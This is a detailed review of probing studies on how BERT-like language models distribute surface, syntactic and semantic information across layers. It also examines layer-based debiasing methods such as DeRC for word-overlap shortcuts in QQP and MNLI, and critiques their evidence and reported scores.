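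Tenney, Das and Pavlick called their work exploratory because they had studied only BERT, and said that further work would have to establish whether the pattern holds in other models. Fayyaz and colleagues later found linguistic information concentrated in earlier layers in XLNet and in later layers in ELECTRA, both relatives of BERT. Tenney and colleagues also cautioned that information may be present even when a probe fails to find it, and that finding it doesn't show how the model uses it. They recommended combining probes with tests of the model's behaviour.

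### Early gains, late weights

The two measures put the tasks in roughly the same order but highlight quite different layers. For many tasks, the cumulative score rose most in layers 1 to 7 of BERT-large, while the mixing weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney, Das and Pavlick attribute the early gains to heuristic shortcuts. Many cases can be guessed from shallow statistics, such as which label usually goes with a word or its neighbours, even if the hard cases need many more layers.

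Earlier experiments by Tenney, Xia and colleagues make this plausible, though they tested ELMo rather than BERT. The researchers let a probe on plain word vectors also use the words immediately before and after each position. Averaged over the tasks, this closed 72% of the gap between word vectors alone and the full ELMo model, and using two words on each side closed 79%. For relations, giving the probe an unordered list of the sentence's words captured more than 70% of ELMo's advantage, since a word like "caused" often indicates the relation.

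The high weights on late layers are compatible with this. A probe with access to every layer can use the layer where the property is easiest to read, which may be well above the layer where most answers first become possible. Tenney, Das and Pavlick observed that the highest weights tended to fall on or just after the last layers that still improved the score. Easy examples are probably still readable there, and the hard ones have become readable too.

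The expected layer therefore depends partly on how many easy examples a dataset contains. *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First* (Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend, 2021) reproduced the original findings but showed that the order of tasks can change with the distance between the words involved.

### "Smoked Toronto"

The order holds on average, but individual sentences can depart from it. Tenney, Das and Pavlick tracked the cumulative probes' predictions layer by layer on sentences they had selected for ambiguity. One begins "he smoked toronto in the playoffs with six hits", where "smoked" means "beat soundly" and "toronto" is a sports team.

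The entity probe labelled "toronto" as a place when it had access to only the lowest layers. According to Tenney, Das and Pavlick's conference poster, the semantic-role probe's prediction had settled by layer 2 or 3 on "toronto" as the thing being smoked, and the entity probe's label changed from place to organisation between layers 3 and 7. On average, entities are resolved before semantic roles, but in this sentence the role was settled first. Tenney, Das and Pavlick interpret this as higher-level information correcting a lower-level decision.

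In another sentence, "china today blacked out a cnn interview", "china today" is the name of a television network but looks like a country followed by a date. The part-of-speech probe switched its label for "today" from common noun to part of a name in layers 3 to 5, and the entity probe switched from date to organisation in layers 4 to 5. The role probe labelled the network as the one doing the blacking out only in layers 6 to 9.

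These changes show that adding layers let the probes read out a different answer. They don't establish that the role of "toronto" caused its entity label to change, because the two sequences of answers came from separately trained probes and could both reflect the same growing context. To test the causal claim, researchers would have to remove the role information from the lower layers and see whether the entity label still changed.

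## Re-testing the claimed order from surface to meaning

According to Niu and colleagues, both 2019 studies of BERT's layers ordered the tasks by inspecting the results. Niu's team ran statistical tests on those results in 2022, and other researchers have changed the labels or tested newer models. The lower end of the order has held up fairly well, since surface properties are usually easiest to read in lower layers. The evidence that meaning comes after syntax is much weaker and depends heavily on which tasks count as semantic.

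The classical pipeline was less strictly ordered than the comparison with BERT suggests. Niu and colleagues recount that the pioneers of machine translation tried to carry ambiguities forward through every stage of analysis. A stricter sequence became popular in the late 1970s and early 1980s, and its proponents soon described it as a convenient abstraction.

### Ranking the ten tasks

Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 if every pair of items comes in the same order in both rankings, −1 if every pair comes in the opposite order, and near 0 if the rankings are unrelated. Niu and colleagues ranked the surface tasks 1, the syntactic tasks 2 and the semantic tasks 3, then compared these ranks with each task's best layer in the table by Jawahar and colleagues. Tau was 0.596 for all ten tasks but only 0.269 without the two surface tasks.

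Sentence length and word content peak at layers 3 and 4, below all eight syntactic and semantic tasks, so every pair of one of them with one of those eight fits the claimed order. Among the 15 pairs of one syntactic and one semantic task, the semantic task peaks later in eight, earlier in three, and at the same layer in four.

Niu and colleagues also assigned each task a separate layer, choosing the assignment that maximised the product of the accuracies. Tau fell to 0.455 for all ten tasks. Without the surface tasks it fell to 0.049, with eight of the 15 pairs in the claimed order and seven in the reverse order. These results give little reason to believe in an order between syntax and meaning, although eight tasks are too few to rule out a modest one.

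The result depends heavily on how the tasks are labelled. Niu and colleagues agreed with a reviewer that tense, subject number and object number are arguably not semantic tasks. If these three count as syntactic, the same best layers give a tau of 0.60 for the eight tasks. That leaves only coordination inversion and odd word out as semantic tasks, and an untrained LSTM did better than BERT on odd word out.

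### Late gains or scattered gains

Niu and colleagues numbered the eight tasks from *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* in pipeline order, with proto-roles and relations last. They then correlated these numbers with the paper's published measures for BERT-large using Pearson's r, which is 1 or −1 if the points lie on a straight line and 0 if there is no linear relation.

| Measure | r with task order | p-value |
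|---|---|---|
| Centre of gravity of the mixing weights | 0.319 | 0.44 |
| Expected layer | 0.933 | 0.0005 |
| Unevenness of the gains across layers | −0.869 | 0.005 |

The correlation for the centre of gravity is not significant, partly because proto-roles and relations come last in the ranking even though their nearly uniform mixing weights put their centres near the middle of the stack.

The correlation for the expected layer is very strong, but Niu and colleagues don't accept it as evidence for the pipeline. They object that layer numbers are ordinal, giving the order of the layers but not the distances between them. If a task gains 10 points at layer 1, 10 at layer 24 and none in between, its expected layer is still 12.5. This objection is perhaps less decisive than it sounds, since a layer number also counts the processing steps so far. But averaging layer numbers treats all steps as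 equal, and layer 2 may change the vectors far more than layer 20 does.

Their other objection seems stronger. The gains on the last three tasks, coreference, proto-roles and relations, are scattered across the layers. That alone can give these tasks a high expected layer, even if the upper layers contribute nothing special. Gains do become more even along the pipeline, with a correlation of −0.869. Task difficulty also correlated strongly with how evenly the gains were spread, so the apparent order from syntax to meaning could partly be an order from easy to hard.

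Niu and colleagues avoided averaging layer numbers by ranking the layers by the size of their gains and comparing this ranking with depth. Gains tended to shrink with depth on all eight tasks, most strongly for parts of speech (tau = 0.659) and least for relations (tau = 0.261). These values still followed the pipeline order (r = −0.793, p = 0.02). However, every task had its largest gain in the first four layers, and six of the eight had it in the first layer.

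Niu and colleagues conclude that the results fit another picture equally well, in which surface, syntactic and semantic information are present together in all the layers, with the semantic information spread more evenly. In both pictures, the upper layers contribute relatively more to the later tasks than to parts of speech, but only the pipeline requires a separate stage for meaning.

### GridLoc: attention over tokens and layers

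Niu and colleagues distrust small differences in accuracy, which depend on chance and on how well the probe generalises. They designed a probe called GridLoc that learns which tokens and layers to use for each sentence, and they treat its weights as the measurement. They applied it to uncased BERT-base and the same ten tasks:

1. BERT processes the sentence, and the probe receives the vectors of all tokens from all layers.
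2. Within each layer, a small recurrent network reads the token vectors and gives each token a weight. The weights add up to one, and the weighted sum of the token vectors becomes the summary vector v_l of layer l.
3. A second attention step gives each layer a weight b_l, again adding up to one, and combines the summaries into a single vector, z = Σ b_l v_l.
4. A small neural classifier predicts the property from z.

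The mixing weights of Tenney, Das and Pavlick are the same for every sentence in a task, whereas GridLoc computes new weights for each sentence. Niu and colleagues trained each probe with 20 random seeds and recorded it after each of 30 epochs, or passes through the training data, which gave 600 results per task. They then compared each task's highest-weighted layer with the three-level ranking:

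| Layer chosen for each task | Tau, all ten tasks | Tau, without surface tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Best single layer | 0.596 | 0.269 |
| One task per layer | 0.455 | 0.049 |
| Highest weight in GridLoc | 0.503 | 0.134 |

GridLoc's results match those of the simpler tests, with surface tasks drawing on lower layers and syntactic and semantic tasks overlapping in the middle and upper ones. Niu and colleagues consider this test more robust because it produces 600 results per task. The repetition reduces the effect of a lucky seed, but successive epochs of one training run are not independent, and there are only ten tasks.

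The highest-weighted layer also varied from sentence to sentence. Its standard deviation ranged from 0.58 layers for tree depth to 2.36 for tense, and it exceeded one layer on six of the ten tasks. On word-order shift, the standard deviation was 2.16 with one seed and 0.78 with another. Many sentences had their highest weight at layer 12 with the first seed, but not with the second. In one run on odd word out, the average weights did not settle until about epoch 15.

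The token weights were much more stable. For nearly every sentence, the probe focused on the same token in all the layers, and the choice usually made linguistic sense:

- For tense, it was the verb or a separate ending such as "-ed".
- For subject and object number, it was the noun in question.
- For coordination inversion, it was the conjunction.
- For top constituents, it was the first word or two of the sentence.
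- For sentence length, it was [CLS].

For a given property, the relevant token is easier to predict than the relevant layer. A probe given only [CLS] cannot select among tokens.

Tree depth was the exception, because its probe gave the most weight to different parts of speech at different layers. On average, prepositions received their highest weight at layer 3.2, verbs at 5.0, pronouns at 6.7, punctuation at 7.2 and nouns at 7.3. Parts of speech all belong to the same stage of the classical pipeline, so Niu and colleagues take this as evidence that information from one stage can be spread across several layers. They also argue that the probe must have used linguistic knowledge in BERT, because the tree-depth labels do not include parts of speech.

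That last argument is not quite conclusive, because prepositions are a small set of very common words, and a probe could pick out "to", "of" and "at" individually without detecting prepositions as a category. Niu and colleagues admit that they don't know how these weights help the probe estimate tree depth.

Niu and colleagues acknowledge that it is disputed whether attention weights measure importance. They consider attention a generally good indicator, and argue that it avoids overfitting because the probe is not trained to produce particular weights. But training still adjusts the weights to reduce the probe's errors, so they can fit accidental patterns in the training data. The variation across seeds is also a reason for caution, because BERT was the same in every run and the differences must come from the probe. GridLoc shows which layers a particular probe relied on, and another probe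 might solve the same task from other layers.

### The same sentences under three labelling schemes

Other versions of BERT show roughly the same order of tasks. De Vries and colleagues found it in Dutch and multilingual models, although the multilingual model's most informative layers were consistently earlier. Kuznetsov and Gurevych found a similar general order in multilingual BERT, but the layers used for semantic roles depended on how linguists had defined the roles.

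The study compared three schemes on the same sentences. In "John gave Mary a book", each scheme labels the roles of John, Mary and the book in the giving. PropBank uses a few numbered roles for all verbs, VerbNet uses about 30 named roles such as Agent and Beneficiary, and FrameNet has separate roles for each kind of situation, such as Buyer and Seller. The English data contained about 13,300 verbs and 23,900 participants, with 5 labels in PropBank, 23 in VerbNet and 189 in FrameNet. The probe was linear and learned separate mixing weights for the verb and the participant.

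For participants, the probes for all three schemes relied mostly on the same layers as a probe for grammatical dependencies. For verbs, the PropBank probe again relied on those layers, but the VerbNet and FrameNet probes relied on lower ones, where probes could identify which word a token belonged to. FrameNet is the most meaning-driven of the three schemes, so if meaning came after syntax, we would expect its probe to give more weight to higher layers. Kuznetsov and Gurevych explain this result by noting that VerbNet and FrameNet group verbs by sense, and that the lower layers already encode information about verb sense.

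The German PropBank labels were converted from FrameNet annotations, and their verb weights resembled those for VerbNet and FrameNet, unlike in English. The German probes had far less training data and were less accurate, at 59% to 73% compared with 92% to 96% in English. Even so, the results suggest that where BERT appears to store semantic roles depends partly on the labelling scheme.

Kuznetsov and Gurevych did find one task that supports the order from syntax to meaning. A probe for whether one sentence entails or contradicts another used deeper layers than the word-level probes. But this probe read the [CLS] vector, while the others read the word vectors. It may therefore have used deeper layers both because the task is more abstract and because [CLS] collects information gradually across layers.

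### Word identity and inflection in 25 models

Most of this evidence comes from BERT and its close relatives. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) probed 25 models in six languages, from BERT-base with 110 million parameters to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. Separate probes predicted each word's lemma, or dictionary form, and its inflection, which for "walked" are "walk" and past tense. They used linear probes and small networks with 64 hidden units, both of which took the vector of the word's last token as input.

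The linear probe was most accurate on lemmas in the first few layers, at 80% to 100%. Its accuracy then fell, from about 90% to 30% in DeBERTa-v3-large, a newer relative of BERT, and from 95% to 25% in Turkish. Accuracy declined less with the small network, so some of the lemma information was still there in a form that a linear probe could not use. On inflection, the linear probe's accuracy stayed between 90% and 100% in nearly every layer and model, with Turkish slightly lower, and the small network barely improved on it.

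The lemma result agrees with the claim that surface information is easiest to read from the lower layers. This is not very surprising, since a word's vector starts out as little more than an identifier for that word. In models that predict the next word, such as Llama, the upper layers also have to turn the current word's vector into a prediction of the next word. A control with arbitrary labels suggested that the lemma probes partly memorised individual words, while the inflection probes learned a more general pattern.

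Inflection doesn't fit into any one stage of the pipeline. Its stable accuracy resembles BERT's flat curve for tense. Li and Subramani also probed training checkpoints of two models, OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B. They found that these patterns arise early in pre-training, so they don't depend on the very long training that newer models receive. Versions of the models trained to follow instructions showed the same patterns.

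These experiments extend the evidence about surface features to much larger models, but they do not settle the order of syntax and meaning. They probed for lemmas and inflections, which are properties of single words, and did not test parsing, semantic roles or coreference.

### Small phrases before the main clause

The ordering within syntax that Someya and colleagues found in BERT comes from a different kind of probe. It does not predict labels, but learns a linear map B after which the distance between two words' vectors should match the number of links between the words in the parse tree:

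d(i, j) = ‖B m_i − B m_j‖

Here m_i is a mixture of word i's vectors from all layers up to a chosen one. An algorithm then joins the words into a tree using the shortest distances, and the score is the share of correct links. In "The concert caused a major stir", the links within "a major stir" belong to a phrase, while the links from "caused" to "concert" and "stir" belong to the main clause. The experiment used 50,000 single-clause sentences from Wikipedia and five random seeds. The order from phrases to main clause appeared in all four sentence patterns tested.

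This is some of the best evidence for a progression within BERT, but it concerns the order of small and large syntactic structures, not the order of syntax and meaning. It relies on the expected layer, so Niu and colleagues' objections apply here too. Links inside a phrase also tend to be shorter than links to the main verb, and Slobodkin and colleagues had already shown that distance can change the order of tasks, so BERT may simply connect nearby words before distant ones.

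The progression did not appear in GPT-2, an older model that processes text from left to right. In both sizes tested, phrases and the main clause had similar expected layers. This may reflect the text available to the layers more than what they compute. GPT-2 processes the subject before the verb, so the subject's vector cannot contain information about the link between them. Someya and colleagues note that their method cannot track how such a model builds a structure from word to word.

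Someya and colleagues also asked whether the timing affects BERT's answers. They gave it 1,000 pairs of sentences such as "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes" and the same sentence with "avoids". BERT-base preferred the correct version in 984 cases and BERT-large in 983. In the failures, the main clause tended to take shape in unusually early layers in BERT-base and unusually late layers in BERT-large. They suggest that there is an optimal range of layers for connecting the main clause. However, the evidence is only 16 failures in BERT-base and 17 in BERT-large, and the two models show opposite patterns. They also did not change the timing to see whether the answers changed.

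### Word meanings without a layer of their own

Relations between word meanings are a natural place to test whether meaning has its own stage in the layers. Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, looked for these relations in Pythia-70M (6 layers), GPT-2 (12 layers) and Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers). They collected 1,000 unrelated word pairs and 1,000 pairs for each of four relations: synonyms, opposites, a more general term ("dog" and "animal") and a more specific term ("dog" and "beagle"). They put each pair into three neutral sentences, such as "Consider A and B together", averaged the token vectors at each layer and trained a linear probe to classify the relation.

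Larger models were more accurate: from Pythia to Llama, best-layer accuracy rose from 68% to 98% on opposites and from 49% to 74% on synonyms. But the best layers for different relations followed no consistent order, and their confidence intervals were wide. Diera and Scherp concluded that there are no distinct relation layers and that most of the signal is in the middle layers.

The centre-of-mass result is better evidence that these relations are readable throughout the models than that they are concentrated in the middle. The centre of mass was calculated by weighting each layer number by the probe's accuracy there, and it was close to half the depth for every relation and model. A completely flat accuracy curve would give exactly half, and the actual curves were not far from flat, since accuracy at the best layer was only 2 to 9 points above the average over all layers.

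In practice, the top layers do not seem to be the best source of meaning either. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) found in *Layer by Layer* that the intermediate layers of large language models often outperform the final layer on a wide range of tasks.

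## Classifiers on every layer of a BERT trained to detect duplicate questions

Wang and colleagues probed for a dataset's shortcut, whereas the preceding experiments probed for properties of language. They trained BERT on QQP and attached a classifier to each layer's [CLS] vector to predict the task's own label, "duplicate" or "non-duplicate". They concluded that low and high layers both encode the biased features, but that low layers encode fewer of the unbiased features a model needs when the shortcut fails. They repeat both conclusions in the abstract of the version published in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*, and their debiasing method, DeRC, depends on them.

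### Pairs that overlap gets right and pairs it gets wrong

Wang and colleagues call a question pair biased if its word overlap is above 70% and its label is "duplicate", or if its overlap is below 30% and its label is "non-duplicate". They call a pair anti-biased if it falls in either overlap range but has the opposite label.

One of the paper's examples is the pair "'Captain' was broken up in 1762" and "'Captain' was rolled up in 1762". The sentences share five of their six words, an overlap of 83%. The correct label is "non-duplicate", which makes the pair anti-biased, and an ordinary BERT gets it wrong.

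By definition, a program that answered only from overlap would get every biased pair right and every anti-biased pair wrong. Random guessing would get half of each group right. Pairs with an overlap between 30% and 70% belong to neither group, but they remain in the training data and the full validation set.

### Loss curves by layer

The training loss on an example is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. A classifier with no information gives each of the two labels a probability of 0.5, so its loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. A classifier that gives 90% to the label that overlap suggests has a loss of 0.11 on a biased pair and 2.30 on an anti-biased one. Plotting the loss separately for the two groups can therefore show when a classifier starts to rely on overlap and when it starts to correct for it.

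Wang and colleagues plotted these curves for the classifiers on layer 4 and the top layer. The two curves look alike on biased training pairs. But the layer-4 classifier has the higher loss on anti-biased pairs, and the classifiers on other layers show similar trends.

These losses are on training pairs, and a deep stack of layers can lower its loss on anti-biased pairs by memorising exceptions one at a time, without learning anything general about meaning. Accuracy on validation pairs is better evidence, and it agrees with the loss curves. On biased pairs, the classifiers on layers 1 to 5 were only slightly less accurate than those on higher layers. All the classifiers were less accurate on anti-biased pairs, and those on layers 1 to 5 were much less accurate than the rest.

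Other experiments have tracked shortcuts during training, but only at the model's final output. In *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) added an artificial shortcut to MNLI. They put a digit in front of the second sentence in 30% of the training examples. The digit encoded the correct label in 60% to 90% of those examples, depending on the run. They tested BERT on two sets that differed only in the digit, which was always right in one and always wrong in the other. Early in training, accuracy reached 100% on the first set and fell to almost 0% on the second.

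In *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models*, Du, Manjunatha and colleagues (2021) split the MNLI training set into a half with strong shortcuts and a hard half. When they trained on the shortcut half first, validation loss fell quickly, then rose once the hard half began. They concluded that models learn shortcut examples first. This is partly true by definition, because their shortcut score is higher for examples on which the model relies on the same words after one epoch as at the end of training. They also froze the encoder for the first epoch, the period these curves cover. The curves therefore seem to describe only the classifier on top, which suggests that the shortcuts were already readable in BERT's output before fine-tuning changed it.

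### Weak layers or hard pairs

Anti-biased pairs may simply be harder. When two questions share 83% of their words but differ in meaning, the difference may depend on one word. Duplicates that share almost no words require the model to recognise the same request in different wording. Even a model that ignored overlap would probably do worse on such pairs, and a weak classifier's accuracy would drop the most.

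Low-layer [CLS] vectors are weak in general. Jawahar and colleagues found that classifiers on the layer-1 vector performed at chance on word order and identified few of the sentence's words. Low layers could therefore do worse than high layers on anti-biased pairs even if classifiers on both relied equally on word overlap. Accuracy far below 50% would suggest reliance on overlap rather than difficulty with the pairs, but Wang and colleagues compare the layers with each other, not with chance. Their experiment also lacks matched test sets like those of Utama and colleagues, in which the same kind of sentence appears with a helpful and a misleading cue. Classifiers on every layer of a model trained with the planted digit would separate greater reliance on the shortcut in low layers from the general weakness of their vectors.

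The results are also weaker evidence of what the layers encode than the conclusions imply. High accuracy on biased pairs doesn't show that a classifier uses overlap, because one that compared the questions' meanings would also get those pairs right. The top layer's drop in accuracy on anti-biased pairs and BERT's very low score on PAWS are better evidence that the top layer has the bias.

A classifier trained on QQP at a low layer learns whatever best predicts QQP's labels. If that is mostly overlap, the classifier may not use other information in the vector. Researchers could test what each layer contains by training one probe per layer to predict overlap and another to detect duplicates among pairs where overlap doesn't help predict the label. Without such probes, the safest conclusion is that a classifier trained on biased data does worse on anti-biased pairs when it reads a low layer,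 because the experiment measures the combined effect of layer and training data.

Wang and colleagues don't specify whether the attached classifiers' losses changed the encoder in this experiment, but a later comparison suggests they may have. For that comparison, the researchers put classifiers on layer 4 and the top layer of an ordinary BERT, and they describe DeRC's extra connection as the only difference between the two models. In DeRC, the layer-4 loss trains layers 1 to 4. If the extra connection is literally the only difference, the layer-4 loss also trained those layers in the ordinary BERT.

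If the twelve-layer experiment worked the same way, its curves show what the first few layers can do when trained directly on the task. Their poor results on anti-biased pairs would then suggest a real limit on what a few layers can compute. But the curves would not show what those layers contain in a BERT trained only through its top classifier. Freezing the fine-tuned encoder before training the inner classifiers, as in DeeBERT, would show that.

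### DeRC: layer 4 helps during training and then leaves

If a low layer holds the shortcut and little else, it can take over the shortcut's work during training, leaving the top layer to learn the rest. DeRC does this in four steps:

1. A low classifier predicts the label from layer 4's [CLS] vector, p_b = softmax(W_b h_4 + b_b). Its loss, L_b, also trains the layers below it.
2. The top classifier receives the sum of the layer-4 and top-layer vectors, p_L = softmax(W_L (h_4 + h_12) + b_L), with loss L_L.
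3. Training minimises L_b + L_L. It blocks the error signal that would flow from the top classifier into h_4 through the added connection.
4. At inference, the model drops h_4 and predicts from softmax(W_L h_12 + b_L).

Because the top classifier is linear, its scores are the sum of a layer-4 part and a top-layer part. Suppose the layer-4 part scores "duplicate" 2 points higher than "not duplicate" for some pair, and the top-layer part is still neutral. The probability of "duplicate" is then 88%, so the error is 12% if the pair is a duplicate and 88% if it isn't. The error signal to the top layer is proportional to this error. It is therefore about seven times as large for an anti-biased pair as for a biased one, and the top layer learns mainly from the pairs that layer 4 gets wrong.

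Product of experts, an older method, works on nearly the same principle. It trains the main model on softmax(log p_d + log p_b), where p_d is the main model's prediction and p_b is a separate biased model's, and then uses the main model alone. Wang and colleagues tested a version, DePoE, with their layer-4 classifier as the biased model. It scored slightly higher than DeRC on MNLI but about 10 points lower on HANS and FEVER. They attribute DeRC's advantage on those two to the added connection, but don't explain why adding the vectors should work so much better than combining the probabilities.

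Blocking the error signal isolates layer 4 only partly. The top loss can still reach layers 1 to 4 through layers 12 to 5. Everything in layer 4 also still flows up the stack, so nothing in the design removes overlap from the top layer. Judging by the title of *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021), debiasing may even have the opposite effect.

Wang and colleagues also acknowledge a drawback of the method. Layer 4 holds some useful information too, and the method makes the top layer less likely to learn it. When they mixed h_4 back in at inference on MNLI, accuracy rose slightly on the validation set but fell greatly on anti-biased examples, so they left h_4 out.

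### A detector on layer 3 that leaves the encoder alone

Two years earlier, Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues, in *End-to-End Self-Debiasing Framework for Robust NLU Training*, had also used a low layer to detect shortcuts. Their detector uses all the tokens at layer 3, rather than [CLS] alone, and combines them with learned attention weights.

If the detector gives the correct label a probability p above 0.8, the example's weight in the main model's loss is reduced to 1 − p. On the MNLI pair "right after the war" and "Just after the war ended", the detector gave "entailment" a probability of 0.95, so a training pair like this would have a weight of 0.05. The method also adds random noise to the layer-3 vectors, with more noise on the tokens that the detector attended to most. This makes those tokens less reliable for the layers above.

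The detector's loss trains only the detector's own half a million parameters, whereas training DeRC's low classifier also changes the layers beneath it. The detector's predictions are therefore better evidence about layer 3 itself, although the main model's training still affects that layer.

In a run that gave all its examples equal weight, the detector fitted 92.9% of the QQP training pairs and 69.7% of the MNLI ones, though some of this may be memorisation. But on an MNLI validation example, it gave "contradiction" a probability of 77% for "well his knees were bothering him yeah" and "He was in tip-top condition", which share almost no words. This suggests that low layers hold some information beyond word overlap, though less than high layers.

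Ghaddar and colleagues treat this as a fault, because the main model learns less from hard examples that the detector solves. They therefore reduce the detector's weight on any example for which the main model gives the correct label a probability below 50%. With this change, the detector's 77% on the example above fell to zero.

Choosing which examples to neglect raised the score on HANS more than adding noise did. The full method scored 71.2%. It scored 68.6% without noise and 62.8% without reweighting the main model's examples, which is almost the same as ordinary BERT.

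### Gains on the out-of-distribution tests

The table gives the accuracies Wang and colleagues report, in percent. The second row is a method by Utama and colleagues. It briefly trains a second BERT on a small sample, such as 500 QQP pairs, to use as its detector, and then gives less weight to the examples this BERT gets right.

| Model | MNLI | HANS | FEVER | FEVER-Symmetric | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
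| BERT | 84.5 | 62.3 | 85.9 | 64.4 | 91.0 | 33.5 |
| Small-sample detector | 82.3 | 69.7 | 87.1 | 65.5 | 85.2 | 57.4 |
| Layer-3 detector | 83.2 | 71.2 | 86.9 | – | 90.2 | 46.5 |
| DePoE | 83.6 | 62.6 | 78.0 | 68.0 | 79.7 | 59.2 |
| DeRC | 82.8 | 72.6 | 88.1 | 71.9 | 88.4 | 59.8 |
| RoBERTa | 87.2 | 73.5 | 89.3 | 66.3 | 91.5 | 40.1 |
| RoBERTa with DeRC | 86.4 | 78.1 | 88.1 | 72.9 | 89.2 | 60.5 |

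DeRC improves BERT by 10.3 points on HANS, 7.5 on FEVER-Symmetric and 26.3 on PAWS. On the ordinary validation sets, it loses 1.7 points on MNLI and 2.6 on QQP, and gains 2.2 on FEVER. With RoBERTa, it gains 4.6, 6.6 and 20.4 points on the three out-of-distribution tests and loses 0.8 to 2.3 points on each validation set. RoBERTa's layer-by-layer losses and accuracies follow almost the same trends as BERT's.

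Comparisons with other methods are less certain. Wang and colleagues copied most of the competing results from earlier papers, whose training settings differed from theirs, and said that those papers lacked the detail needed to reproduce the rest. They also don't report how much their results varied across runs, while Ghaddar and colleagues found a standard deviation of 2.3 points on PAWS over six runs. This makes DeRC's 1.4-point lead on HANS hard to interpret.

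The PAWS gain, from 33.5% to 59.8%, has a more serious problem because the two scores may come from different test sets. BERT's 33.5% is the score that Zhang and colleagues published for 677 pairs made from Quora questions, and *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (2019) reports a similar 32.2% on that set. Wang and colleagues list their PAWS test set as having 8,000 pairs, which is the size of the set Zhang and colleagues made from Wikipedia, and the sentence about "Captain" reads much more like Wikipedia than like Quora.

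59.8% is also not a high score on either dataset. Always answering "non-duplicate" would score 55.8% on the Wikipedia set and 68.7% on the Quora set. RoBERTa's rise from 40.1% to 60.5% is probably a fairer measure of the gain, since both numbers seem to come from the same experiment, but its final score is about the same.

FEVER-Symmetric also has two versions. Du and colleagues' BERT scored 54.0% on the first and 62.4% on the second. The layer-3 detector raised accuracy on the first version from 55.1% to 63.8%. Wang and colleagues leave that result out of their table, and they seem to have used the second version, since their own baseline is 64.4%. The detector's gain of 8.7 points is larger than DeRC's 7.5, but gains on different versions are not strictly comparable.

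### Does the low layer have to be low?

Wang and colleagues chose layer 4 by looking for a large gap between accuracy on biased and anti-biased pairs. They avoided the lowest layers because some biases involve syntax, which those layers may not capture. They then tried every layer from 1 to 7. DeRC did well on all three out-of-distribution tests with every layer, and only slightly worse with layers 1 and 2.

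Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the choice of layer carries over between tasks, but it also makes their explanation less specific. They count layers 1 to 5 as low, whereas layers 6 and 7 are in the middle of BERT, where several of the syntactic and semantic properties tested by Jawahar and colleagues were easiest to detect. If layer 7 works about as well as layer 4, the method may only need a classifier somewhat weaker than the top one, because a weaker classifier tends to get the easy examples right and the hard ones wrong. The small-sample detector is some evidence for this, since it is a full twelve-layer BERT trained on very little data. Testing the layers up to 11 would have shown whether depth matters.

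### Earlier layers that generalise better

Research on images seems to show the opposite. In *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization*, Uselis and Oh (2025) found that earlier layers often work better than the last one when the data change. They froze publicly available image classifiers and trained a linear classifier on each layer's output. Their networks were mostly ResNets, which build up features through local filters, and vision Transformers, which apply attention to patches of the image.

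Some of Uselis and Oh's tests involve shortcuts much like those in QQP. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, hair colour is correlated with gender, so blond men are rare. In Waterbirds, the background is a clue to the type of bird. Uselis and Oh score a model by its accuracy on the group where it does worst. For ResNets, with classifiers trained only on the original data, using the best earlier layer instead of the last raised this score from 56.0% to 82.0% on CelebA and from 79.4% to 87.1% on Waterbirds.

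They also trained the classifiers on plenty of data from the changed distribution, to see how much useful information each layer held. The best earlier layer beat the last by the following margins, in percentage points:

| Test | ResNet | Vision Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Digits with misleading colours | +16.8 | +1.1 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs with added noise | +6.3 | +1.3 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs with added noise | +1.6 | −0.2 |

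BERT's architecture is closer to a vision Transformer's than to a ResNet's, so the large gains seen in ResNets may not carry over to it. However, the comparison leaves out CelebA and Waterbirds, where ResNets had some of the largest gains. Uselis and Oh also used validation data from the changed distribution to pick the best layer, even when they trained the classifiers without such data. Someone who didn't know what change to expect couldn't choose the layer this way.

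Much of the apparent conflict arises because the two studies compare different layers. Wang and colleagues compare layers 1 to 5 of BERT with the layers above, while Uselis and Oh compare the last layer with the best of the others, which is often not very early. On Waterbirds, layer 7 of 8 did better than layer 8. On CelebA, layer 5 did well, which is about the same relative depth as layer 7 or 8 in BERT-base. It is quite possible that layer 9 of a BERT trained on QQP handles anti-biased pairs better than both layer 4 and layer 12.

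The Waterbirds results also show that a classifier's score depends on its training data as well as on the information in the layer. Classifiers on layers 7 and 8 scored 94.0% and 93.9% when trained with data from the changed distribution, but 86.7% and 79.4% when trained with only the original data. The last layer held the useful information, but the classifier trained on the original data used it less well. Classifiers on low layers of BERT could have the same problem, and Wang and colleagues' experiment would not reveal it because they trained their classifiers only on ordinary QQP data.

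Uselis and Oh suggest that the last layer adapts too closely to the training examples, perhaps by memorising the rare ones. To test this, they measured how far new images of a group lie from the training images of the same group, relative to the distances among those training images. For rare groups, this relative distance was greatest at the last layer, so a classifier fitted to the training images there would do worse on new ones. BERT may similarly memorise anti-biased training pairs, which is another reason to prefer validation accuracy to training loss.

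The best layer may also depend on the shortcut. *OOD-Probe* (Zhu, Shahtalebi and Rudzicz, 2022) trained probes to predict an image's domain in networks trained with 22 different methods. The probes detected the rotation of handwritten digits best in the lower layers, and the style of a picture, such as photograph or cartoon, best in the middle layers. This pattern varied much more between datasets than between training methods.

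Word overlap is a fairly simple cue, so a classifier on layer 4 could be expected to use it. BERT also learns subtler cues. In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) had a language model rewrite short texts in the style of Shakespeare or Hemingway, and paired each style with an emotion that BERT had to recognise. BERT's accuracy was 73.7% when this pairing held and 18.7% when they reversed it. They did not examine individual layers, so we don't know whether a detector on layer 3 or 4 would catch this kind of shortcut.

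## How much of a bias remains in debiased models

Debiasing methods such as DeRC raise accuracy on test sets where a shortcut fails. The higher accuracy shows that the model's answers have changed, but its internal vectors may still encode the shortcut. Mendelson and Belinkov tested for this in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) by probing the final [CLS] vector of ordinary and debiased BERT models. In most of their comparisons, the biased feature was easier to extract from the debiased model.

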